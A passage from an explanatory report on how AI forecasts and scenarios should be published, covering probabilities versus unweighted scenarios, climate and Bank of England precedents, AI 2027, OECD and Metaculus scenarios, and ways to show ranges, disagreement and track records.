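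For example, suppose a government can spend £1 billion on an emergency team that would prevent £40 billion of damage if AI progress took off and would be useless otherwise. The team is worth its cost if the chance of a take-off is above 1/40, or 2.5%. Two advisers who put that chance at 5% and 50% would both support funding the team, so they do not need to resolve their disagreement. If the team cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 25% and they would have to resolve it. The method therefore shows when a probability matters, but a government still needs one when the threshold falls between its advisers' estimates.

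Official AI scenarios now rely heavily on the idea of deep uncertainty. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five futures but treats their likelihood as out of scope, because it holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also wrote five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty. The British scenarios cannot divide 100% among them because they are not mutually exclusive, and the real future may combine several or move from one to another. To attach probabilities, a publisher would have to ask which scenario fits best, and would then face the same difficulties as LEAP's organizers.

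But the claim that data cannot help is too strong. The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios because the evidence had changed. The evidence it cites includes METR's finding that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time had grown from those taking a human roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to those taking 12 hours in February 2026. It also makes probability judgments in words, saying that AI systems will "likely" act more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies "are expected" to keep their hold on the most advanced AI, or something close to it.

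In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise American officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single estimates to optimize around. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the review suggests that officials likewise ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" It recommends choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, above all those nobody has a plan for. It also recommends deciding in advance what evidence would prompt officials to reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

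The review describes trends in computing power and investment as having real predictive value, and it calls for more conditional forecasts. It notes that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

Language models drafted most of the review's prose under the researchers' direction. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, and they report correcting false citations and overconfident claims. They describe the review as a synthesis of existing work, so its advice rests on argument and on the analogy with defense planning. They did not test whether officials plan better with scenarios than with probabilities.

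### The forecasters' case

Readers who get no probabilities will supply their own, often without noticing. The Government Office for Science sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories: AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gives a take-off 20%, while one who treats the three trajectories as equally likely gives it 33%. With the OECD's four scenarios, a reader who does the same would give the fastest one 25%. These differences depend only on how the scenarios are counted and grouped.

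Choosing the scenarios already involves a judgment about likelihood. For its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, to make 32 possible futures. The team discarded the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios but stops in none, although the OECD had included a future without further progress four months earlier. Sarma and colleagues at RAND mention that AI could enter another "winter", a long period with few advances, but do not develop that scenario. They may have left it out only because of scope, but readers could easily conclude that RAND considers a winter unlikely. Printing a probability would let readers see the judgment and disagree with it.

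The forecasters also argue that each detail added to a story can only lower its probability, yet often makes it more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters, published the next year in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The second group gave the higher estimate because the invasion supplied a good explanation for the suspension.

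A long scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a scenario has ten important steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may still conclude that the scenario is the most probable future.

Asking for probabilities does not automatically fix this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. They found so many of the outcomes plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this than dogmatic ones. An organizer should therefore collect probabilities before asking panelists to write or read stories, and check that they add up to 100%.

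Some of the dispute disappears once both sides specify what the probability applies to. Any story as detailed as a novel has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so a probability for that exact sequence of events would be useless. A forecaster can still give a useful probability for the broad class of futures the story illustrates, such as those in which AI automates its own research before 2028.

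### What happened in climate projection

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 without assigning a probability to any of them. In its next assessment, the panel used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to scenarios without probabilities. A government planning sea defenses needs to know whether 5.8°C of warming is a serious prospect or a remote one. Schneider argued that if the people who wrote the scenarios didn't give probabilities, others who knew less would guess them. He showed that different, seemingly harmless assumptions about the scenarios led to quite different chances of severe warming.

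Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They feared that experts' probabilities would make opinion look like science and the uncertainty look smaller than it was. Nobody can rerun a century of population growth, politics and invention and count the results, as natural scientists can often do with an experiment. Defenders of unweighted scenarios also point out that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, perhaps after reading the scenarios.

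Schneider's prediction came true within months, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely in a paper in *Science* that July and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. His opponents' argument about repetition is also weaker than it looks, because a probability can express a degree of belief about an event that will happen only once, as every forecast of AGI does. Their fear of false precision is more persuasive, but it justifies publishing the range of experts' probabilities rather than withholding them all.

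The next generation of scenarios led to a worse misunderstanding. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases, the highest of which was RCP8.5. It assumed a fast-growing population, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and its emissions were near the top of the range for published scenarios without climate policy. Its developers described its emissions as "comparatively high", but many later papers and news stories called it "business as usual", which sounds like the path the world is already on.

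In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (*Nature*, 2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as a business-as-usual scenario. RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, which they considered highly unlikely. Existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of the pathway, so it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Both arguments could be right, because the pathways differ little in their early decades. In 2021 the IPCC also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

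RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and readers treated that assumption as a prediction. They can easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. Someone who reads about the Take-Off scenario in a newspaper may think it describes what will happen with those policies in place. A probability beside RCP8.5 would not have prevented every misuse, but it would have been harder to overlook than a caution in a technical paper.

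### What happened at the Bank of England

The Bank of England began by publishing probabilities and later received advice to present them differently. From 1996 it published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that show how likely inflation is to fall within each range and that widen further into the future. The committee that sets interest rates chose the fan's width and whether it leaned upward or downward, partly by looking at past forecast errors.

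Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank's earlier forecasts, and the Bank later commissioned a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In the review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (April 2024), he recommended abolishing the fan charts because they had weak conceptual foundations, the public paid them little attention, and the Bank could convey most of their information more directly. A fan chart shows how uncertain the committee is, but not what it is uncertain about or how it would respond. Bernanke wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish selected scenarios that help explain its decisions.

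The Bank has since moved in that direction. Its November 2024 Monetary Policy Report described three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure might fade, and based the central projection on the middle one. The May 2025 report gave figures for two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent pressure on wages and prices, but no probability for either. In November 2025 the Bank also began publishing a short statement from each committee member, which lets readers see who is worried about which risk.

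This is good evidence that scenarios can explain a forecast, but weaker evidence that an AI panel should drop its probabilities. The Bank can replace a fan chart with a sentence about its average past error because it makes the same forecast every quarter and soon learns the outcome. No such record exists for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The Bank's scenarios also help people anticipate its own interest rate decisions, and an AI panel controls nothing comparable. Even the Bank's readers lose some information without probabilities, because two scenarios on either side of a central forecast look equally likely when most of the committee may consider one much likelier.

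### AI 2027 and the year in its title

AI 2027 is among the most widely read unweighted scenarios, with millions of readers according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It tells a detailed story, with numerical forecasts in a side panel and more in the appendices. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, though he thought some details quite unlikely. He thought the story's guess about its AI systems' goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, but that any other specific guess would also have been unlikely.

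Lifland also explains why a story made only of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. The best guess for any month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of three years without such an event is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will therefore describe a future with too few extraordinary events. If the missing events would mostly cause delays, as a war or a strict new law might, AGI will also arrive earlier in the story than in the writer's own median forecast.

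When the team started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By the time they published in April 2025, he still considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was no longer his median, and Lifland's median was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland says they Kept the original dates because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Updating a number in a table would have been much quicker.

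Some journalists mistook the most likely year for a median and took the date on the group's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's opinion. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Readers remembered the scenario's title rather than the medians the forecasters already had, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

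The story has two endings. In one, companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and humanity survives, with some luck. The authors considered the race ending more likely, but they wrote both, partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. While writing the second ending, they tried to describe a slowdown that would work even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, and could not find one that seemed realistic. Kahn would have recognized this as a proper use of a scenario. A reader who sees two endings side by side may still assume that each has a 50% chance. The authors had their own differing probabilities and could have printed them where the story divides.

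The year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the recommended one. Readers learn only from the explanation that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive government action.

### The OECD's four futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases the OECD's scenarios on published research, extrapolated trends and advice from experts, nine of whom were interviewed.

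| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, unreliably | Give detailed instructions and check the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month | Set the direction and the limits |
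| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people | Collaborate where necessary |

The paper assigns no probabilities because of the uncertainty about AI's future. But the experts did not regard the scenarios as equally likely. When asked what performance they expected in 2030, they described levels that matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios, though they considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. The executive summary reports their uncertainty and their view that nobody can rule out any of the four scenarios, but it omits what they expected, so a minister who reads only the summary misses the closest thing in the paper to a forecast. The summary could have included that expectation in one sentence without inventing probabilities.

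The International AI Safety Report 2026, which scientists prepare for governments, presents all four of the paper's scenarios as plausible, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins repeats this to its clients. "Plausible" can describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so readers have to guess how likely the experts consider each scenario.

An unweighted set is also hard to update. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and their "stalls" scenario has AI remaining at roughly that level. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR estimate from that December that a leading model could complete software tasks of nearly five hours half the time. By February the figure was 12 hours. This evidence covers only software tasks, but it makes a plateau at the October 2025 level look much less likely. Progress could still stall in 2027, as the OECD paper allows. With dated probabilities, the OECD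 could lower one and raise another when such evidence arrives, instead of having to rewrite the set or leave "stalls" on the list unchanged.

### Stories with numbers beside them

The AI Pathways workshop, which Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, tried a mixture. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030:

- society enforces a limit on AI
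- an international body controls a single superintelligence
- people gradually lose control to the AI systems of competing companies
- an AI improves itself and drives humanity extinct

They gave these scenarios no probabilities. Instead, they worked with experts to find the developments that would push the world toward each scenario, and about 20 participants made forecasts about those developments and possible policies. For example, the participants' median estimate was a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, or 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first.

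On average, only five or six people answered each question. With five answers, the median is one person's estimate. Metaculus told readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more evidence, more thought or different participants could easily change them. Few publishers of AI forecasts say this so directly.

The workshop's main conclusion still relied on these numbers. Participants were most hopeful about two policies: restricting AI programs from using a language model to improve themselves, and export controls that would stop Americans from openly releasing the most powerful models.

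| Policy | Chance of the policy by 2027 | Self-improving AI with the policy | Self-improving AI otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on calls | 7% | 67% | 90% |
| Restrictions on calls and export controls | 5% | 60% | 90% |

Restrictions on calls seem to lower the risk by 23 points, to 67%. But these restrictions have a 7% probability, and five of those seven percentage points also include export controls, with a risk of 60%. Taken literally, the figures imply that the risk with restrictions on calls alone would be (0.07 × 67% − 0.05 × 60%) / 0.02 ≈ 85%, which is hardly an improvement. If the 60% had been 65%, the result would have been 72%. Medians from so few people cannot support either figure, and they are conditional forecasts, which do not show what effect a policy would have. A warning about low resilience should appear with the conclusion as well as the method.

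Probabilities do have the advantage that they can be checked against events. The participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then the leading AI model, by 2027. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so on standard tests by early 2025, which suggests that 45% was too low. Nobody can score the four stories this way. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes a separate project, also called AI Pathways, that similarly combines two futures for 2035, neither assigned a probability, with Metaculus questions about their milestones.

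Forecasts can be hard to interpret when they are not connected to scenarios. At a conference in October 2024, Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis asked 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters to imagine the effects of three levels of AI in 2030. For the most powerful level, some described 40% unemployment and a government-paid basic income. The participants then made forecasts based on their own expectations, without assuming any scenario. They predicted only a 2% rise in global unemployment and 9% fewer programmers by 2030. They may have thought the most powerful AI very unlikely, or they may have written more dramatic scenarios than they believed. The organizers mention a third explanation, that AI will spread slowly even if it improves quickly. In that case, 40% unemployment by 2030 looks too high even for the most powerful level. Asking each participant how likely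 the three levels were would have helped to separate these explanations.

Most publishers would probably do best to assign probabilities to a few broad, mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, and to illustrate those outcomes with stories. If panelists disagree widely, publishers can show the range of their individual probabilities. A story needs no probability of its own, but readers should know which outcome it illustrates and whether its date is a median, a most likely year or a goal. For AI 2027, one line under the title would have been enough: "Set in one of the years we consider most likely for AGI; our medians are later (2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland)."

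## Presenting ranges, reasons and track record to readers

A line under a title helps only if readers understand it as the writer intended, and experiments show that they often don't. Most of these experiments were about climate, unemployment or disease, so applying their results to forecasts of AI takes some judgment.

### Numbers and words

The IPCC gives certain words a fixed meaning in its reports, such as "likely" for a probability above 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions,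 and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

| Word | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The readings of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may partly reflect awkward wording, since three of the six sentences with those terms contained a double negative ("very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue"), which a publisher should also avoid.

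In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), they collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and readers in every sample took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the average share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%, so most still conflicted with the definition shown. For "very unlikely" and "very likely", the share roughly doubled.

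The IPCC's overlapping ranges may explain some of this, because "likely" could mean 66% to 90% or 66% to 100%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used sentences from American intelligence reports, where the official ranges don't overlap one another. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability each sentence could mean, then measured how far that range overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets.

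Putting the range behind a link, or in a box that appears when the reader hovers the mouse, brought no substantial improvement. In the 2014 study, people opened the linked table only one time in eight. If a forecasting site keeps its definition of AGI behind a link, most visitors will probably never see it.

These experiments only test whether people can repeat a probability, not whether they can use it, but they give a panel little reason to turn its numbers into words. The IPCC's "unlikely" would cover both the economists' 14% for rapid AI progress and a 32% chance. People who prefer words usually worry that a number looks too precise. A panel can address that by adding the spread, as in "14% on average, with half of the economists between 7% and 20%". If a publisher wants to write that AGI is "likely" by some year, it should add the percentage in brackets every time.

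### Whether a range costs trust

Publishers sometimes leave out a range for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this concern. In one, participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four experiments and gives each format's effect, in standard deviations, relative to showing only the number. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

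| | Range beside the number | Statement that the number is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A range therefore reduced trust much less than a vague warning did. The results were similar for migration, a contested subject, whatever people already thought about it. The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not differ significantly. Calling it "an estimated 3.9%" had no detectable effect on perceived certainty or trust, so a publisher can't rely on that word to convey uncertainty.

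When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not find the number noticeably more or less uncertain, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. Few readers will know whether 26 years is a wide range for the arrival of AGI. A publisher can help by printing the range from a familiar forecast next to it, or by explaining what the two ends would mean, for example that a child born today would be 13 or 39 when AGI arrives.

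These numbers all described the present, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. They told some of 2,309 British adults that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. But people who saw the range did not consider the forecast any more uncertain than people who saw only 591 did. This may partly explain why the range did not significantly affect trust.

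In a larger study by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a present-day statistic lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. But Kerr and colleagues cite a study by other researchers in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a reanalysis of older studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

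On balance, the evidence favors printing the range with the central number and gives little support for vague wording. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) tested written forecasts and found that readers trusted the most concrete version most, and that italicizing the hedging words lowered their trust. None of these studies covered a forecast decades ahead, where the range comes from experts' opinions rather than a sample or a model, and readers may be less forgiving of such a range. A small loss of trust in the number would not be a problem, though, if readers had trusted it too much.

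### Bands and curves

A shaded band shows where a range begins and ends. A density curve also shows its shape, because the curve is higher where the forecasters put more probability. The shape matters most when the curve has two peaks, because a band shades the years between them just as darkly, even though hardly any forecasters consider those years likely.

In a 1987 experiment by Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan, many people mistook the highest point of a density curve for its average. The researchers recommended printing a cumulative curve directly above the density curve, with the average marked on both. A cumulative curve suits AGI forecasts because it shows the probability of arrival by each year, so readers can look up 2040 without estimating an area. Another option is to draw 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. When Matthew Kay and colleagues tested forecasts of bus arrival times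 in 2016, people read dots slightly more consistently than a density curve.

This evidence is thinner than the evidence on words, so a publisher should test the chart on its own readers. *Striking a Balance* (2024) describes an easily copied method. Participants looked at a forecast of deaths from a disease, then clicked on the chart to mark their best guess for four weeks ahead and the highest and lowest outcomes they thought possible. If an AGI chart shows a range of 2039 to 2065 and most test readers mark 2047 to 2053, the publisher should redraw the chart.

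The caption also has to explain what the range is. Karger and colleagues' public summary gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, and their paper gives a pooled range of 44.8% to 64.7%. The first describes a typical economist's uncertainty, and the second adds the disagreement between economists. Without an explanation, a reader who saw both would probably think one was a mistake. The pooled distribution also has more than 14% of its probability below 45%, where the researchers cut off the scale. They mark that share at the edge of their chart, which a plain band could not show.

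### Showing who disagrees

Many publishers plot a panel's median forecast as a line that moves with each new survey. Suppose a panel of 11 people forecasts the year AGI will arrive. Five expect it early, five late, and one in between.

| Survey | Early five | One in between | Late five | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2038 | 2045 | 2052 | 2045 |
| 2025 | 2034 | 2045 | 2060 | 2045 |
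| 2026 | 2030 | 2045 | 2070 | 2045 |

Ten of the 11 people have changed their forecasts and the camps are now 40 years apart, but the median line is flat, so readers will think nothing has happened. If the person in between then joins the early camp, the median falls by 15 years and readers will see a headline about a dramatic shift, although only one person has changed their mind since.

A row of dots, one for each forecaster, would show all of this. Dots work for panels of up to about a hundred people, and they need no statistical explanation. Panelists should agree beforehand to being shown this way, because an unusual answer from a small group can identify the person who gave it.

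Subgroup medians help only if people disagree mainly along group lines. In the economic survey, Karger and colleagues report that differences between groups were generally small compared with those within them. For example, the middle half of the economists gave slow AI progress a probability of 17% to 60%, and so did the middle half of the AI experts. A chart of the two medians would give the impression of near agreement, even though the members of each profession disagree widely among themselves. Dividing the panel into two camps at its median would be just as misleading, because any set of answers has a higher and a lower half, but two camps exist only if few people are in between.

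The pooled distribution combines uncertainty and disagreement, so readers cannot tell them apart from the curve alone. If ten people each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving around 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving around 2070, their pooled curve has the same two peaks as it would if half the panel were confident in 2030 and the other half in 2070. Printing the dots below the curve lets readers see which is the case.

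### The best case on each side

Readers who can see that forecasters disagree will want to know why. A publisher should print the best case for a high estimate and the best case for a low one, at equal length, instead of listing the most common reasons. It should also have each case approved by someone who holds that view.

Karger and colleagues did part of this in their public summary. They described the main arguments of the fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts of economic growth by 2030, but not those of the lowest fifth. The reasons they gave for modest growth come from economists in general. One of the two arguments they listed for the top fifth, made by some respondents, was that American GDP might stop being a useful measure or that the United States might no longer exist. This is not really a case for high growth and belongs with the limits of the forecast.

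Each case should name the scenario it depends on and something readers can watch. The survey's less publicized questions provide good candidates.

| | Growth well above 2.5% a year | Growth of about 2.5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | AI makes scientific breakthroughs that raise productivity enough to outweigh an aging population and political trouble | Businesses take decades to reorganize around a new technology, and power plants and data centers take years to build |
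| Scenario | Mostly rapid progress | Any scenario |
| What would weaken it | Labor productivity is still growing by about 2% a year in 2030 (economists expect 3.2% if progress is rapid) | AI assists with a quarter of work hours by 2030, up from about 3% in 2024 (economists expect 8% if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid) |

Neither indicator is decisive. People could use AI for a quarter of their working hours and get little more done, so businesses could adopt it quickly while growth stayed low. Someone who expects breakthroughs could also say in 2030 that they are only a few years late. But readers will at least know which facts the two sides consider relevant.

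### What a track record can show

Forecasters with a good record deserve more attention, and some AI forecasts are now old enough to check. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament answered short-term questions as well as questions about extinction. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. The table shows the probability they had given to what happened.

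| AI result by summer 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse than one, but a publisher who counts them as four separate failures exaggerates an already bad record. If the four results had been independent, the experts' answers would imply a chance of about 0.2% that all of them happened, and the superforecasters' answers about 0.003%. They were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind them all. If they could only happen together, the chances would be as high as 8.6% for the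 experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

The experts did less badly than the superforecasters on AI, but the institute's results don't support the conclusion that their long-term forecasts are better too. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-term accuracy had no clear relationship to how likely they thought extinction was. The skeptics and concerned experts who debated AI risk in 2023 mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century, so even a perfect record on AI progress would leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

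A panel that has repeatedly expected slower progress than happened has probably also put some later milestones too far in the future, so readers can reasonably move its forecasts of AI's abilities somewhat earlier. How much earlier is a guess, because the longest forecasts in the table covered only three years and AI could meet new obstacles in the 2030s. Readers have less reason to adjust forecasts of economic growth or employment, which depend on how people use AI.

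A published track record should list every question that has come due, with the forecast beside the outcome. It should include a simple comparison, such as a forecast that the recent trend continues, because easy questions can make a panel look skilled. It should also state the longest period over which the panel's forecasts have been tested. For most forecasts of AGI, that period will be a few years, while the forecast itself looks 20 or more years ahead.

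### What has changed since last time

A panel's median forecast can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five panelists expect AGI in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so the median is 2050. The two with the latest dates leave, and two newcomers answer 2034 and 2038. The median is now 2038, 12 years earlier, although the three who stayed did not change their answers.

The remedy is to report separate results for the people who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it repeated LEAP's question about how much AI will matter by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with the credit card at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases came from people changing their estimates, although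 those who stay on a panel for a year may differ from those who leave.

The institute also reported how individual answers changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Many of the large changes canceled out, so the headline that experts have "updated upward" is correct but could lead readers to think that everyone's answer rose slightly.

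If the organizer rewrites a question, half of the panel should answer the old version and half the new one in the same round. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the wording, which the organizer can subtract from the total change in the forecast. If the organizer can't split the panel, the chart should have a gap where the question changed. The same applies when the definition of AGI changes or when a team moves from one milestone to another, as the AI Futures forecasters did between August and November.

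Some forecasts also change just because time passes. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, has a median arrival date between 13 and 14 years away. If a year passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median date moves a year later. A headline saying that she has become more pessimistic about AI progress would be wrong.

A report can explain a change in the group's forecast in one line: "The median moved from 2050 to 2046; among the 180 people who answered both times, it moved from 2050 to 2048, and the question did not change." Readers can then see that about half of the shift came from new members.

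### A one-page statement

The survey by Karger and colleagues contains nearly everything needed to write a careful statement. A statement about economic growth in the late 2040s could look like this:

> **How fast will the American economy grow in 2045–2049?**
>
> Economists expect about 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. They give rapid progress a 14% chance on average.
>
> | AI progress by the end of 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–2049 |
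> |---|---|---|
> | Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 39% | 2.0% |
> | Moderate: AI does most five-day programming jobs | 47% | 2.8% |
> | Rapid: AI outperforms people at most tasks | 14% | 3.5% |
>
> If progress is rapid, a typical economist's 80% range is 1.0% to 7.0%. Including disagreement between economists raises the upper end to 8.4%. With no scenario assumed, the range that includes disagreement is 0.7% to 4.6% for 2025–2029, and uncertainty grows for later years.
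>
> Growth averaged 2.4% a year in 2021–2025. Two other forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.
>
> Growth could be higher if AI produces scientific breakthroughs that raise productivity across the economy. Rising labor productivity would be a sign of this.
>
> Growth could be lower because new technologies spread slowly, the population is aging, and energy and chips may run short. The number of working hours that involve AI would show how fast it is spreading.
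>
> The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, as a panel of experts would judge it, not how widely people use it. The table shows what economists expect in each scenario, not how much growth AI would cause.
>
> Of the 69 economists on the panel, 64 answered this question. About 3% of all the experts invited finished the survey. AI experts expect more growth: 3.0% overall and 5.3% if progress is rapid.
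>
> Growth figures are medians and probabilities are averages, both weighted to match the experience and location of the economists invited. The scenario rows need not combine to exactly 2.5%.
>
> The answers were collected from October 2025 to February 2026 and published in March 2026.
>
> Nobody has tested these economists' forecasts 20 years ahead. Few of them think rapid progress is likely, so they may have thought less about that row.

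The panel line is plain so that it doesn't overstate the respondents' credentials. In their public summary, Karger and colleagues call the respondents "69 leading economists". According to their paper, the economists who took part were less cited than those invited, and 37% had published in one of the field's top five journals. They are well qualified, but "leading" suggests more than that. The paper also gives two figures for labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress, 59.3% in the text and 59.1% in a chart. Producing both from one data file would prevent such mismatches.

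A newspaper might summarize the page in one sentence: "Economists expect AI to leave US growth at about 2.5% a year, a survey has found." The figure is right, but a reader would probably assume it covers the next few years rather than the late 2040s. The sentence also suggests that economists expect little from AI, although they give moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance and their growth forecast is about one percentage point higher than the two comparable ones. The words "AI to leave" also present the figure as a claim about AI's effect, when it is a forecast of growth with all factors considered.

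The rapid scenario and the possibility of 7% growth are also missing, so a finance minister would not learn that there is anything to prepare for. She also would not learn that AI experts expect much more growth from the same technology, or that the economists expect less mainly because new technology spreads slowly, which she could check against what businesses in her own country are doing.

The publisher can avoid some of the loss, because journalists often copy the first sentence they are given. It could offer this one: "Economists expect US growth of about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI advances very quickly by 2030, which they give a 14% chance." This sentence is longer and still leaves out the range, the panel and the reasons, but it keeps the date, the scenario and its probability.

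## Whether decision makers use forecasts and their stated assumptions

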